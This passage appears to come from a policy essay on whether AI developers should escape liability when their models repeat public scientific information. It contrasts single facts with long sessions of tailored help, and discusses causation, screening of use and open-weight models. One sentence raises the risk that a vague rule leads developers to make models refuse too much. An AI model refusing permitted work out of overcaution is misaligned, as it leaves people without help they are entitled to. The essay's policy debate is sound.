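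A second reason is to protect free inquiry. Scientists publish methods so that others can check and use them, and much of public health depends on this. If legislators treat public science as dangerous whenever a model repeats it, it becomes harder to explain why journals, search engines and teachers should be free to repeat it. *The Progressive*'s editors had a similar worry about journalism.

The last reason is causation, since laws generally hold people responsible for harm that their conduct helped cause. If an attacker would have found the same sentence with a search engine, the model's copy made no difference to the harm.

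All three reasons are persuasive when the model supplies a single fact. They are less persuasive for a long working session, where the model helps mainly by assembling and tailoring information quickly. The causation argument also assumes what it needs to show, that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. This is an empirical claim about people, which the existence of a public source doesn't establish.

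Supporters of an exclusion can reply that people already provide this kind of help. Review articles assemble scattered findings, tutors tailor them, and a good librarian can save a reader weeks, all without being required to produce a safety case. If assembly and explanation were enough to make public information dangerous, the same principle would apply to much of education.

The comparison with a tutor is fair, but it leaves out scale and supervision. A tutor teaches a few people, usually knows who they are, and may notice an alarming request, while a model can help millions of strangers at any hour. This difference is a reason for a company to screen how its service is used, which it can do without making any public fact off limits. That reason is weaker for a model with public weights, because nobody can screen how it is used.

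Another practical objection is that a rule based on assembly and tailoring is vague, and developers may respond by making their models refuse too much. An exclusion for public information gives developers something to check, which is a reason to keep it for individual facts and count sustained help separately. A developer relying on the exclusion can be asked for the public source, which takes minutes to find for a boiling point or a published seal size. For a two-week exchange in which a model chose the papers, reconciled them and diagnosed three failed attempts, no comparable source would exist, and the developer would need a trial showing that similar people did about as well without the model.
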